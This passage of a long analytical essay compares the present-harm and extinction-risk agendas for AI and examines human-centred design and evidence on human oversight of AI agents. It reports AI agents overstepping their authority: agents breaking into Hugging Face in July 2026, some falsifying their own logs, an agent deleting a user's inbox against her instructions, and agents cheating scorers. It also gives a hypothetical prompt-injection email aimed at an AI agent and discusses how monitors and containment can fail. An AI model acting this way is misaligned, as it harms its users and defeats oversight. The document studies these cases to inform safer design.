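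Other harms occur before a product reaches users. Democracy Now!'s *Empire of AI* (2026) summarises the reporter Karen Hao's findings on the exploitation of workers in Kenya and on attempts to take fresh water from communities in Chile. *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyans took home $1.32 to $2 an hour for reading descriptions of abuse so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid them.

### Blaming the machine

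In their 2023 reply, the *Stochastic Parrots* group argued that people who talk about software as if it had a mind hold the software responsible instead of its builders. Gebru told The Markup, an investigative news site, that such language lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems".

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) gives the example of the system card, a document on the model's training and failures, that OpenAI published when it released GPT-4. The card included the now famous story of how GPT-4 got a human worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep robots out, but it left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. Including those details shows what the researchers and the model did together, which makes the story less frightening and makes it clearer who was in charge.

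At least one company has tried this excuse in a legal dispute. When an Air Canada chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about a discount, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal hearing the small claim called this a "remarkable" submission, rejected it, and in February 2024 ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

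People can also believe that a system acts autonomously and still hold its owner responsible. In many countries a person who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does, however carefully they built the cage, because nobody can fully control a tiger. After the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, newspapers wrote about "rogue" agents, but the investigations were largely about what OpenAI had failed to secure or notice. So this argument is a good reason to write carefully about AI, but it does little to show that AI shouldn't be limited.

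Gebru's more recent version of the argument is about lobbying. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), an interview of 1 October, she accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid being "liable through existing laws". A recent example was the set of voluntary safety standards that Trump and the heads of leading technology firms had signed two days earlier, as Goodman (2026) recounts in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. Amodei's November proposal fits her account less well, since he wants binding law that leaves liability intact.

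### Evidence and conjecture

Good laws are easier to write about harms that have already happened. Legislators can define the offence, a court can identify a victim and a defendant, and researchers can check afterwards whether the harm declined. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in Prospect that if we build regulation around "a future fantasy" we "lose sight of where the real power lies".

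In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment. They say AI does none of these, because it depends on people for its electricity and chips. To do without us, a machine would need either mines, factories, shipping and power stations that run with no human labour, or control of weapons of mass destruction. The steps towards either, which they call "checkpoints", would be slow and visible, and people could intervene at each one.

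They add that laws against hypothetical dangers can do damage now. A ban on publishing AI models and their training data might make sense against a system that could escape onto the internet, but it could also make AI less transparent and help monopolies. Legislatures can pass only so many laws a year, so making extinction risk a global priority must take effort from something else. Several experiments have tested whether it takes that effort from present harms.

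The argument about checkpoints has held up only in part. Nobody has built a secret, fully automated economy, and robots still lag far behind software. But Richards and colleagues wrote that we would know in advance when the danger was becoming credible, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into another company. Richards and colleagues also recognise that an AI might persuade people to build things for it. They propose teaching people to resist manipulation, as firms train staff to spot fraudulent emails. That seems optimistic, given how often such emails still deceive people.

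They also asked why anyone who found the risk plausible did not want to stop all AI research immediately, and suspected that most researchers would refuse to. That was a fair challenge in 2023. Three years later, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies asked for the means to slow down, and two members of Congress proposed to ban superintelligence. Most researchers still haven't asked for a halt, but more than a handful of people now follow the argument to its conclusion.

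People who put present harms first don't object to thinking ahead. Mitchell (2024) told a US Senate committee that she had spent her years at Google trying to foresee how products might go wrong, while promotions and pay rises pushed her colleagues to launch as much as possible. She asks for foresight about a particular product and the people it will reach, which is easier than predicting what a machine nobody has built might do.

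When laws wait for proof of harm, people are hurt in the meantime. Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to minors 21 months after Sewell Setzer died. A society can learn from such a death, but it might not be able to learn from a loss of control over AI. Documented harms therefore deserve priority where the aim is a law that works soon, though undocumented dangers may still deserve laws too. Richards and colleagues partly concede this, since they want some research on extinction to continue and deny only that the risk of extinction from AI belongs beside climate change and nuclear war.

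### Whose danger counts

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging service Signal, objects on moral grounds to putting AI's future threats ahead of its present harms. Belshaw, in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, quotes her on the low-paid workers, Black people, women and disabled people whom AI already endangers. She says that waiting for a threat that includes the most privileged person alive implies that threats to the others "don’t matter until they matter for that most privileged person in the world". Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

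In November 2026, Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that she had asked Elon Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. By that standard, a disaster that killed half of humanity, most of them poor, would rank lower. Gebru thinks billionaires fear extinction because so little else threatens them.

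Whittaker's objection only partly answers the limits agenda. Supporters of that agenda do not propose to wait for anything, and they too complain that a few companies are risking the lives of people who have no say. But the objection does apply to calculations of expected lives saved, because someone chose to count only deaths.

In Prospect, Bender laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says journalists treat people inside the industry as authorities and either ignore its critics or label them sceptics. She wants many kinds of expertise, presumably including that of people who study labour, law and language.

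Evan Hubinger's warnings about AI drew much more attention after he joined Anthropic. According to *Πόσο ρεαλιστικές είναι οι προβλέψεις για αφανισμό της ανθρωπότητας σε 10 χρόνια*, a Reporter.gr article relaying the *Washington Post*, he warned in 2022 that a sufficiently capable AI would murder us once it believed it could. He worked at an obscure non-profit then, and few people noticed. In September 2026 he said something similar as a team leader at Anthropic, and people viewed his post tens of millions of times. His new job may explain some of the difference but not all of it, since AI agents had broken into companies' servers by then.

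Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, could testify to what people there believe, but not to whether they are right about the future. He adds that the media too rarely separate the two. In the Greek report, Nathan Lambert, a former researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, credits the safety movement with having foreseen recent progress, but says this doesn't make its more speculative predictions true.

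### Whether doom sells

Outsiders' most common accusation is that warnings of extinction are advertisements. They argue that a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and that customers and investors want power. The BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* adds that fear of an apocalypse distracts the public from the damage companies are already doing. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender told the BBC the warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Quanta Magazine applies the same argument to system cards, which companies publish voluntarily, and suggests that frightening stories about a product may be "the best advertising money can’t buy".

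Some people with no connection to the human-centred agenda also make this charge. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* quotes Andrew Ng calling the September 2026 warnings a "wave of PR". The investor Steve Eisman thinks AI companies have no protection from competitors and are trying to "manufacture a crisis that will create regulation".

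Some of the circumstances do look bad. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Musk signed the institute's pause letter within weeks of registering his own AI company. Gebru told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic were making the debate more heated because they planned to sell shares and wanted defence contracts.

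But many of the people who give these warnings have no product to sell. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories of the extinction statement of May 2023, including Sam Altman but also Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely. Coxon had resigned too, and the journalist Amrith Ramkumar pointed out on TPT, a public television station in Minnesota, that Coxon did not necessarily have anything to gain from regulation. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, years before anyone could buy a chatbot of this kind. The *Stochastic Parrots* group's answer in 2023 was that academics in the field depend on Silicon Valley's money. That is true of many, but the same objection would disqualify critics of the warnings. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who helped write the 2023 case against prioritising extinction, is a vice-president of Google, and Mitchell worked for the AI company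 Hugging Face when she criticised the letter.

The companies' interests are mixed, too. A slowdown would delay the products that bring in revenue. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both oppose one, according to Asianet Newsable, although more fear should help them too if fear sells AI. A company might boast that its AI is dangerously powerful, but it would hardly advertise that its controls fail. Much of what Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 was about failures of control, which would not reassure a bank deciding whether to let AI agents into its computers.

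The marketing charge can also become impossible to refute if selling shares, postponing a sale and supporting an option to pause all count as evidence for it. Gebru said that the companies had stoked fear because they were about to sell shares, and then that they were using that fear as an excuse not to sell. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute treats even Anthropic's statement that the world should have the option to pause as an attempt to spread "fear, uncertainty and doubt".

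Not everyone who repeats the warnings is selling something, either. Senator Sanders held a panel on the existential threat of AI, which Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised at length in a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*. They may think the industry has misled him, but then their objection is to the industry's claims, and a sales motive doesn't show whether those claims are false. That motive probably does explain some of the wording of company documents and some of the publicity. Eisman's suspicion that large firms want rules their smaller rivals can't afford is harder to dismiss, because it would still apply if the danger were real.

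### Autonomous weapons and the position in late 2026

Critics who put present harms first now often mention autonomous weapons, which could kill on an enormous scale. This concern is an old one, not a retreat from the view that we should worry about biased software before catastrophes. Whittaker and other Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Richards and colleagues listed military misuse among the pressing risks in 2023. They argued that a flawed, fairly stupid system in charge of nuclear missiles would be more likely to kill millions than a superintelligent one.

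The underlying principle also remains the same, since people decide to build such weapons, governments buy them, and both can be held to account. The newer element is a suspicion of treating AI as a national security issue. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, a Bulgarian report of Gebru's CNN interview, says she fears that this framing takes decisions about AI out of public debate and draws attention away from discrimination and the power of a few companies. She urges citizens to help decide which technologies companies should build and who should answer for them.

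Weapons weaken the version of the argument that treats catastrophe as science fiction and only everyday injustice as real. The two sides still disagree about whether disaster would come mainly from people who use AI badly or from machines that people can no longer stop.

Alex Turner, who says he left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, considers extinction the greater danger. According to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026), he told a conference in October that there is a one-in-three chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years. While some critics dismiss such warnings as marketing, Turner compared the parts of the industry that call the risk fake to tobacco companies that lied about lung cancer. His one-in-three figure is a guess, like others of its kind. But objecting to how people were using AI strongly enough to leave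 his job did not make him less afraid of what AI might do by itself.

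## What human-centred design requires and whether it can contain advanced AI

Some supporters of the human-centred agenda think good design can address much of the fear of losing control. On his project's web page, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2022) promises that his approach "will reduce the prospects for out-of-control technologies". If he is right, better products could achieve part of what supporters of the limits agenda want from a slowdown.

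### Control and automation as separate scales

For decades engineers ranked automated systems on a single scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 version has ten levels. At the first, the person does everything without help. At the fifth, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the sixth, the person has a limited time to veto it, and at the tenth, the computer ignores the person. On this scale, a designer who wants more automation has to accept less human control.

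Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the ladder with two independent scales, one for automation and one for human control. A phone camera is high on both. The software sets the focus and exposure and corrects for shaking hands, while the photographer chooses the picture and the moment. He also works through four designs for a device that gives pain relief after surgery:

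| | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Little patient control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine. | A machine varies the dose by time of day, activity and body sensors, which can't tell how much pain the patient feels. |
| **Much patient control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for more. A lock blocks another dose for 6 to 10 minutes and caps the total over a few hours. | The patient squeezes a trigger, software fits the dose to the patient and the disease, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of devices. |

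Even in the design he prefers, the patient can't take an overdose. He uses "human control" to mean that a person can get what they want from a machine and understand what it is doing, which is compatible with firm limits on both the person and the machine.

He doesn't want every system to be high on both scales. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, so its makers must rely on extremely careful design and testing. A pianist wants to play without help. Too much automation can also be dangerous. Boeing's designers were so sure of one automatic system on the 737 MAX that they left it out of the manual, and pilots weren't trained to override it. Two crashes killed 346 people. Too much human control is dangerous as well, so a lock stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the plane is on the ground.

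The framework's weak point is that nobody has a good way to measure a system's position on either scale, and Shneiderman asks for research on this. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of work on human-AI collaboration, puts a word processor with a spell-checker low on both scales, whereas Shneiderman cites spell-checking as automation that preserves the user's control. If experts can't agree about a spell-checker, a company could probably choose whatever position it liked for its AI agent.

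In a later essay, *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, Shneiderman (2022) makes the idea of control more precise by pointing out that people can control a machine over longer periods than its decisions take. On an airliner, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane minute by minute, ground controllers and managers change flight plans by the hour, and managers schedule maintenance by the week. This is his best answer to the complaint that computers are too fast for us, since nobody needs to approve each engine adjustment. But it works on an airliner because engineers know very well what the engine controls will do between human decisions.

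### Tools or agents

Shneiderman also wants designers to stop imagining computers as colleagues, and he offers four other images. A *supertool*, such as a navigation app, makes a person much better at something while leaving the choices to them. People operate a *tele-bot*, such as a surgical robot or a Mars rover, from a distance. In a *control centre*, such as a hospital's, staff watch over many machines or patients at once. *Active appliances*, such as dishwashers and pacemakers, do a job by themselves within settings that people choose. In a keynote, Shneiderman quoted the makers of the da Vinci surgical system: "Robots don't perform surgery." The surgeon performs the operation and is responsible if it goes wrong.

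Critics think he conflates two ideas. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) reports their objection that a machine can be a teammate of humans, cooperating on a shared problem, without being anything like a *human* teammate. That seems right, and people can refuse to treat software as a person and still give it a large part of a job.

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab wanted people to delegate tasks to software agents. She and Shneiderman debated this twice in early 1997, and excerpts appeared as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes 1997). Maes used *software agent* to mean a program that learns a user's interests, takes the initiative, adapts as those interests change, and keeps running while the user does something else. She argued that computers were getting more complicated while their users were becoming less expert and had more to do, and that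 overloaded people have to delegate. She said she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so. In her written statement for the second debate, in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller 1997), she predicted that agents would give almost anyone the kind of support staff that only a privileged few had.

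Shneiderman defended *direct manipulation*, his term for interfaces in which users see the objects they are working on and act on them in quick, small, reversible steps, such as dragging a file to the wastebasket. He argued that users who can predict what a system will do are willing to take responsibility for it, whereas talk of intelligent agents encourages people to blame the computer. He also complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include the supervision of agents as a topic.

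During one debate, a colleague of Maes's borrowed Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and nearly all his photographs came out blurred because he didn't know which part of the frame the camera used to focus. Shneiderman divided the blame between himself for not explaining this, the photographer, and perhaps the manufacturer. The incident illustrates how hard it is to assign responsibility even when a machine automates only the focusing of a lens.

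Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on adaptive software, as long as it worked out of sight and what users saw stayed predictable. Maes's own selling agent also had a strict limit on its authority. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a second-hand U2 album and never to go below $9.

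When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes replied that she worked on problems where errors do little harm, because it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing. If an agent suggests the wrong web page, nothing much happens. In 2026 people delegate to agents, as Maes predicted, but they also give them access to their bank accounts, where errors can do more harm than she assumed.

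### Measures for teams, companies and industries

A good interface can't make up for a careless company, so the framework also covers management and law. Shneiderman (2020), in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, lists fifteen measures:

- Software teams keep audit trails, follow workflows suited to machine learning, test whether the system works, test it for bias, and build interfaces that explain its decisions.
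- Organisations have leaders who commit themselves to safety, hire and train people for it, report failures and near misses, hold internal reviews, and follow industry standards.
- Whole industries face government regulation, audits by accounting firms, insurers who pay for failures, pressure from civil society, and standards from professional and research bodies.

In Communications of the ACM, Shneiderman takes civil aviation as his model and asks for a "flight data recorder for every robot", so that investigators can reconstruct an accident or near miss and engineers can prevent the next one. Insurers could refuse to cover unsafe systems, as they already do with unsafe buildings. He credits a campaign group, the Algorithmic Justice League, with getting large companies to reduce the racial and gender bias of their face-recognition products within two years.

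The 2021 essay *Human-Centered AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls a new National Algorithms Safety Board "an appealing notion" but says strengthening existing agencies is more realistic. Readers who replied in the same magazine, in *Maintaining Control Over AI*, wanted companies and public bodies to assess a system's effects before using it, report publicly on the results, and obey enforceable standards.

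Aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes. The same method suits hiring tools and self-driving cars, whose failures are bad but leave people able to investigate them. Near misses can extend the method to worse dangers if someone recognises them as near misses. OpenAI did not recognise the ones that occurred in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

### An agent that acts on someone's accounts

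Suppose a man lets an AI agent use his email and bank account, and asks it to delete old newsletters and pay the household bills. Four design features would prevent different kinds of trouble.

A preview shows him what the agent is about to do. The list of 2,000 newsletters includes 40 messages from his bank that the agent mistook for advertising, and he takes them out. A preview catches mistakes that he would recognise if he looked. It doesn't help if he approves the list without reading it, or if a forged bill is so convincing that he would have paid it himself.

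Next, a scammer sends him an email with hidden instructions for any AI that reads it to transfer $5,000 to a stranger. Suppose the bank lets the agent pay only companies he has paid before, up to $200 at a time and $500 a day. The transfer fails even if the scammer has completely fooled the agent. Without the daily cap, an agent that misread an electricity bill could make 25 payments of $200 overnight. This limit serves the same purpose as the $9 floor on the album and the lock on the pain device.

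The bank has to enforce the limit, because an agent might not follow an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, said she had told an agent to suggest changes to her inbox and wait for her approval. It lost track of the instruction and began deleting her messages, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. If the agent had not had permission to delete messages, it could not have deleted them even after losing track of the instruction.

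If the agent pays his gym twice every month, a log won't prevent the first double payment, but it lets him find the error, ask for the money back and stop it from happening again. The bank should write this log too, since an agent could falsify its own, as some did in the July attack.

An undo function lets users reverse an AI agent's mistake if they notice it in time. They might have 30 days to restore a deleted message and until the evening to cancel a payment. But they can't undo the disclosure once the agent has emailed their medical history to a stranger, so actions like that need a preview beforehand or a limit on what the agent can do.

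With all four, the agent does nearly all the work and he still decides what it may do, so the design scores high on both of Shneiderman's scales. This is much better than an agent with his password and no restrictions. But it depends on whether he can understand a list of emails and a bank statement, and whether he bothers to read them.

### How well people supervise machines

Governments have relied heavily on human oversight, often without checking that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and can't reliably tell the two apart. The policies then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable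 and letting the agency and the vendor blame the official who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

Green would make an agency justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get democratic approval before it starts. Some of this resembles Shneiderman's independent oversight, but Green would make the agency prove that people can supervise the system, which many existing policies assume.

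The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT. It pooled 370 measurements from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation (effect size −0.23), the usual measure of how widely scores vary. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.39 to −0.07, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

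The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Working together improved on people alone by 0.46 when the people were better, but was worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right only 69% of the time because the people overruled the AI too often. Explanations of the AI's reasoning made no significant difference on average, which weakens the case for one of Shneiderman's fifteen measures.

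Human supervision may still be useful. Combinations of people and AI beat people working alone by a wide margin (an effect size of 0.64). They also did better on tasks that involved creating something than on decisions, although only about a tenth of the measurements came from creative tasks. More importantly, the experiments measured average performance on routine problems. A supervisor who makes an AI slightly less accurate every day but stops one ruinous payment may be well worth having. The meta-analysis did not test this, but it does cast doubt on the hope that a person will notice when a usually reliable system makes an error.

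Newer studies deal with agents directly. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju asked 248 people to use an AI agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Participants could correct the agent's plan and then oversee each step. This worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in when needed, but plans that only looked plausible easily misled them. That is a problem for previews, since modern language models' plans nearly always look plausible.

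In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new interface meant to make an agent's record of its actions easier to check. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident in their judgements, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. That is a drawback in a safety feature, because supervisors who feel confident may stop checking.

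Outside the laboratory, people soon tire of being asked for permission. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. This may be complacency, or it may be a sensible change from approving every step to watching and stepping in, as Shneiderman's airline managers do. We can't tell which from these figures, because they don't show how many of the approved actions users should have refused.

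### Work that people can't follow, and companies that don't comply

People can't effectively check work that is too fast or too difficult for them to follow. More staff can help with speed. Checking the roughly 70,000 messages and files from the July attack at one minute each would take nearly 1,170 hours, or a week's work for about 29 people, which OpenAI could easily afford. Difficulty is a worse problem, because if no one person can tell whether a piece of code contains a hidden flaw, a hundred people may not be able to either.

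There are two good replies. First, checking an answer is often much easier than producing it, as with a sudoku, so a supervisor can sometimes test a result without understanding how the machine reached it. Second, a limit on authority doesn't require anyone to understand the agent; for example, the bank will refuse the $5,000 transfer however clever the reasoning behind it.

The sudoku reply works only where somebody can write a reliable test, which is harder when agents look for ways to cheat the scorer. The other reply works only while the limit holds. The locks that Shneiderman admires are on ovens, trains and jet engines, which don't search for ways around them. Better barriers might well have held OpenAI's agents in July, but containing a capable agent is harder than making an oven safe, and designers can't be sure they have succeeded.

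Even a perfect design standard restrains only the companies that adopt it. A company that asks its customers to approve every payment may lose them to a rival whose agent doesn't ask. Communications of the ACM reports that sceptics worry competition will make commitments to safety culture "modest and fleeting". Shneiderman proposes annual safety reports and independent oversight, but admits that companies may take years to make serious commitments. Law can make a standard compulsory, as the EU's AI Act does by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems. But a product standard doesn't necessarily cover what a laboratory does before it has a product, such as the test that led to the July attack.

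A supporter of human-centred design can answer that these are reasons not to build such systems, because a machine that nobody can supervise fails the standard. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, come close to this position. They would let AI decide low-risk matters, require people to supervise moderate-risk ones, and reserve the final decision on high-risk ones for people. They call human controllability "a prerequisite", but they also write that autonomous systems act faster than people can react and are often hard to understand, which makes direct supervision impossible. If both claims are right, some systems should not be built yet. Liu and Xu nevertheless want human control "without constraining technological progress", and holding those systems back would constrain it.

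Shneiderman accepts prohibitions in some cases. In Issues in Science and Technology, he wrote that no weapons system should be fully autonomous, although a year earlier he had listed defensive weapons among the machines that must act too fast for human control. He has not drawn the same conclusion about frontier models. In *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) described fears that AI poses existential threats as unfounded, and he rejects the idea that autonomous machines can exceed human intelligence in any meaningful sense. Someone who believes that will expect people to be able to follow the machine's work, or at least learn how.

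Someone who doubts that human-centred design can contain advanced AI can keep all of its principles and still arrive at something very like the limits agenda. The principle "Do not deploy what people cannot control" becomes a cap on advanced AI once the most capable systems fail that test. The remaining disagreement is largely about when to apply the test. Human-centred designers usually judge a particular use, so they might accept a model in a translation app but reject the same model in an agent that controls a power station. Many supporters of limits want the test applied before a company trains the model, because a sufficiently capable system could do damage before anyone had decided what to use it for.

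## The case that the two agendas support each other

People who say the two agendas support each other usually mean more than that good design may require a limit on advanced AI. They make at least four claims: that misleading labels make the disagreement look worse than it is, that "AI safety" properly defined covers present harms as well as extinction, that present harms could add up to a catastrophe, and that both sides can back the same law for different reasons. Each claim needs its own support, because we can't learn whether deepfakes make a society more likely to collapse by arguing about definitions.

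### What the labels run together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, separate four questions that people mix up when they call a problem near-term or long-term:

- *Capabilities*: does the problem come from AI systems that exist now, or from much more advanced ones?
- *Impacts*: does it affect society at once, or far into the future?
- *Certainty*: do researchers understand it well, or is it speculative?
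- *Extremity*: should researchers study harms of every size, or mainly very large ones?

Each answer is a matter of degree. Writers often use one question to define "near-term" and another to define "long-term". Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to AI policy described near-term issues as those society already faces and long-term issues as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, when AI is far more advanced, so surveillance counts as both.

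Two cases show how much the labels obscure. For years the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents went far beyond what anyone had authorised them to do.

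| | The Dutch benefits model | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | Fairly simple statistics | Some of the most capable models in existence |
| **Impacts** | Debts and family troubles that lasted for years | An attack that lasted days and hurt nobody |
| **Certainty** | The Dutch privacy regulator confirmed the discrimination. | Investigators confirmed the attack, but what abler agents would do is conjecture. |
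| **Extremity** | Ruinous for many families in one country | Small so far, but some fear a far larger repeat |

The benefits model did more lasting damage than the runaway agents, though most people would call the benefits model a near-term problem and the agents a long-term one. People who think documented events should come first therefore have a reason to study the agents, as do those who care about lasting effects to study the benefits model. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect problems like the benefits model, such as injustices that simple algorithms cause today and that may be very hard to reverse.

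Clearer terms won't make everyone agree. The harms we understand best are rarely the most extreme ones, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension is a central cause of the divide. The divide also reflects disagreements about values, such as whether we owe more to people alive today than to future people, and about facts, such as how fast AI will progress and whether research done now can help. Andrew Ng, for instance, once said he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

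But better terms can at least help people see what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that superhuman AI was no threat because experts did not expect it soon. Bostrom had never claimed that it would come soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two actually disagreed about whether working on the problem was already important and useful. Debating that question directly would be better, even if they still disagreed.

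Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) make a similar point about people in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether a few companies have an undemocratic amount of power, and whether publishing powerful models is dangerous, among other questions. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 combinations of answers, and the stereotypes describe two of them. In one, people care about bias and exploited workers and think the excitement about AI is hype. In the other, they care about extinction and think the excitement is justified.

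People's answers tend to cluster. When opinions fall into two mutually exclusive sets, conflict researchers call it *ideological sorting*, and Bristow and colleagues warn that it makes destructive conflict more likely. Sorting slows when someone publicly agrees with the other side or disagrees with their own, a person they call a *surprising validator*. Alex Turner, who objects to autonomous weapons but fears extinction more, is an example.

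However, institutions can stay divided even when people's opinions are mixed. Many voters, for example, hold views that fit neither party but still have only two parties to choose from. In research, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between AI safety and AI ethics.

### Whether "AI safety" should mean preventing catastrophe

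The use of the word "safety" has also changed. The blog post *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* describes a researcher who claimed to do "alignment" and not "that crazy safety stuff", and says that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, ask which definition of AI safety would be most useful. They say a good definition should explain what the field's existing work has in common and help to reduce harm. On their proposed definition, research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and using AI systems. That includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They reject the narrower "catastrophic conception", on which the field is only or mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause.

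The narrower definition doesn't explain well what the work has in common. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods apply to harms of any size. A language model can write both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because it learned from text containing both. Under the narrower definition, an experiment on today's models counts as safety research only if the researchers add a claim about how the result applies to catastrophes from future models, so the same experiment could count when one team runs it and not when another does.

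Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the narrower definition does less to reduce harm. They compare two imaginary research communities. In one, funders choose projects and politicians choose advisers based on how much harm they can help prevent. In the other, anything aimed at present or smaller harms automatically loses priority, however promising it is. They expect the second to prevent less harm. They add that AI companies could use the narrower definition to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

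Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a broader field would not have to neglect catastrophes. Work on catastrophes would lose only its *automatic* priority, they say, and would still come first if it turned out to be the best way to reduce harm, though they suspect it wouldn't.

 

The point about the field's existing work is persuasive, but the comparison of the two communities proves little. A community that always picks the projects that prevent the most harm will obviously prevent more harm than one that doesn't. No funder can pick projects this way, because nobody can measure how much a project lowers the chance of a disaster that has never happened. A committee that judges every proposal on its evidence will tend to favour harms that are already documented. A protected budget for rare disasters may therefore be sensible, just as a country can have nuclear inspectors without making each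 inspection compete with road safety for funding.

The broader definition also leaves out much of the human-centred agenda. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say questions about power and legitimacy, justice for people AI has harmed, and openness valued for its own sake often fall outside AI safety, because they aren't mainly about reducing harm. For example, a parent who loses a benefit may be entitled to know why even if the decision was correct.

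A broader name might not change who sets the priorities, either. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, pointed out that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while they cut the teams that dealt with harm from current systems. They considered the field's mainly technical agenda inadequate. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want both kinds of research in the same conferences and journals, both kinds of expert in political discussions, and no separate "ethics" and "safety" teams inside AI companies. These practical changes would probably do more than a new definition.

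### How present harms might add up to a collapse

In a 2023 interview with CNN, Geoffrey Hinton said that Timnit Gebru's concerns were different from his and not "existentially serious". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues against separating the two kinds of concern so sharply.

She calls the usual picture *decisive* risk, in which one abrupt event wipes out humanity or permanently cripples it. The standard example is a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips. It seizes computers, then factories and power stations, and each gain makes it harder to stop. In *accumulative* risk, which doesn't require any single system to be superintelligent, many smaller disruptions weaken a society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't reverse.

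Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. One path through it goes like this:

1. Convincing fakes fill the media until people no longer trust news or official statements.
2. Criminals hijack badly secured household devices and build them into large botnets.
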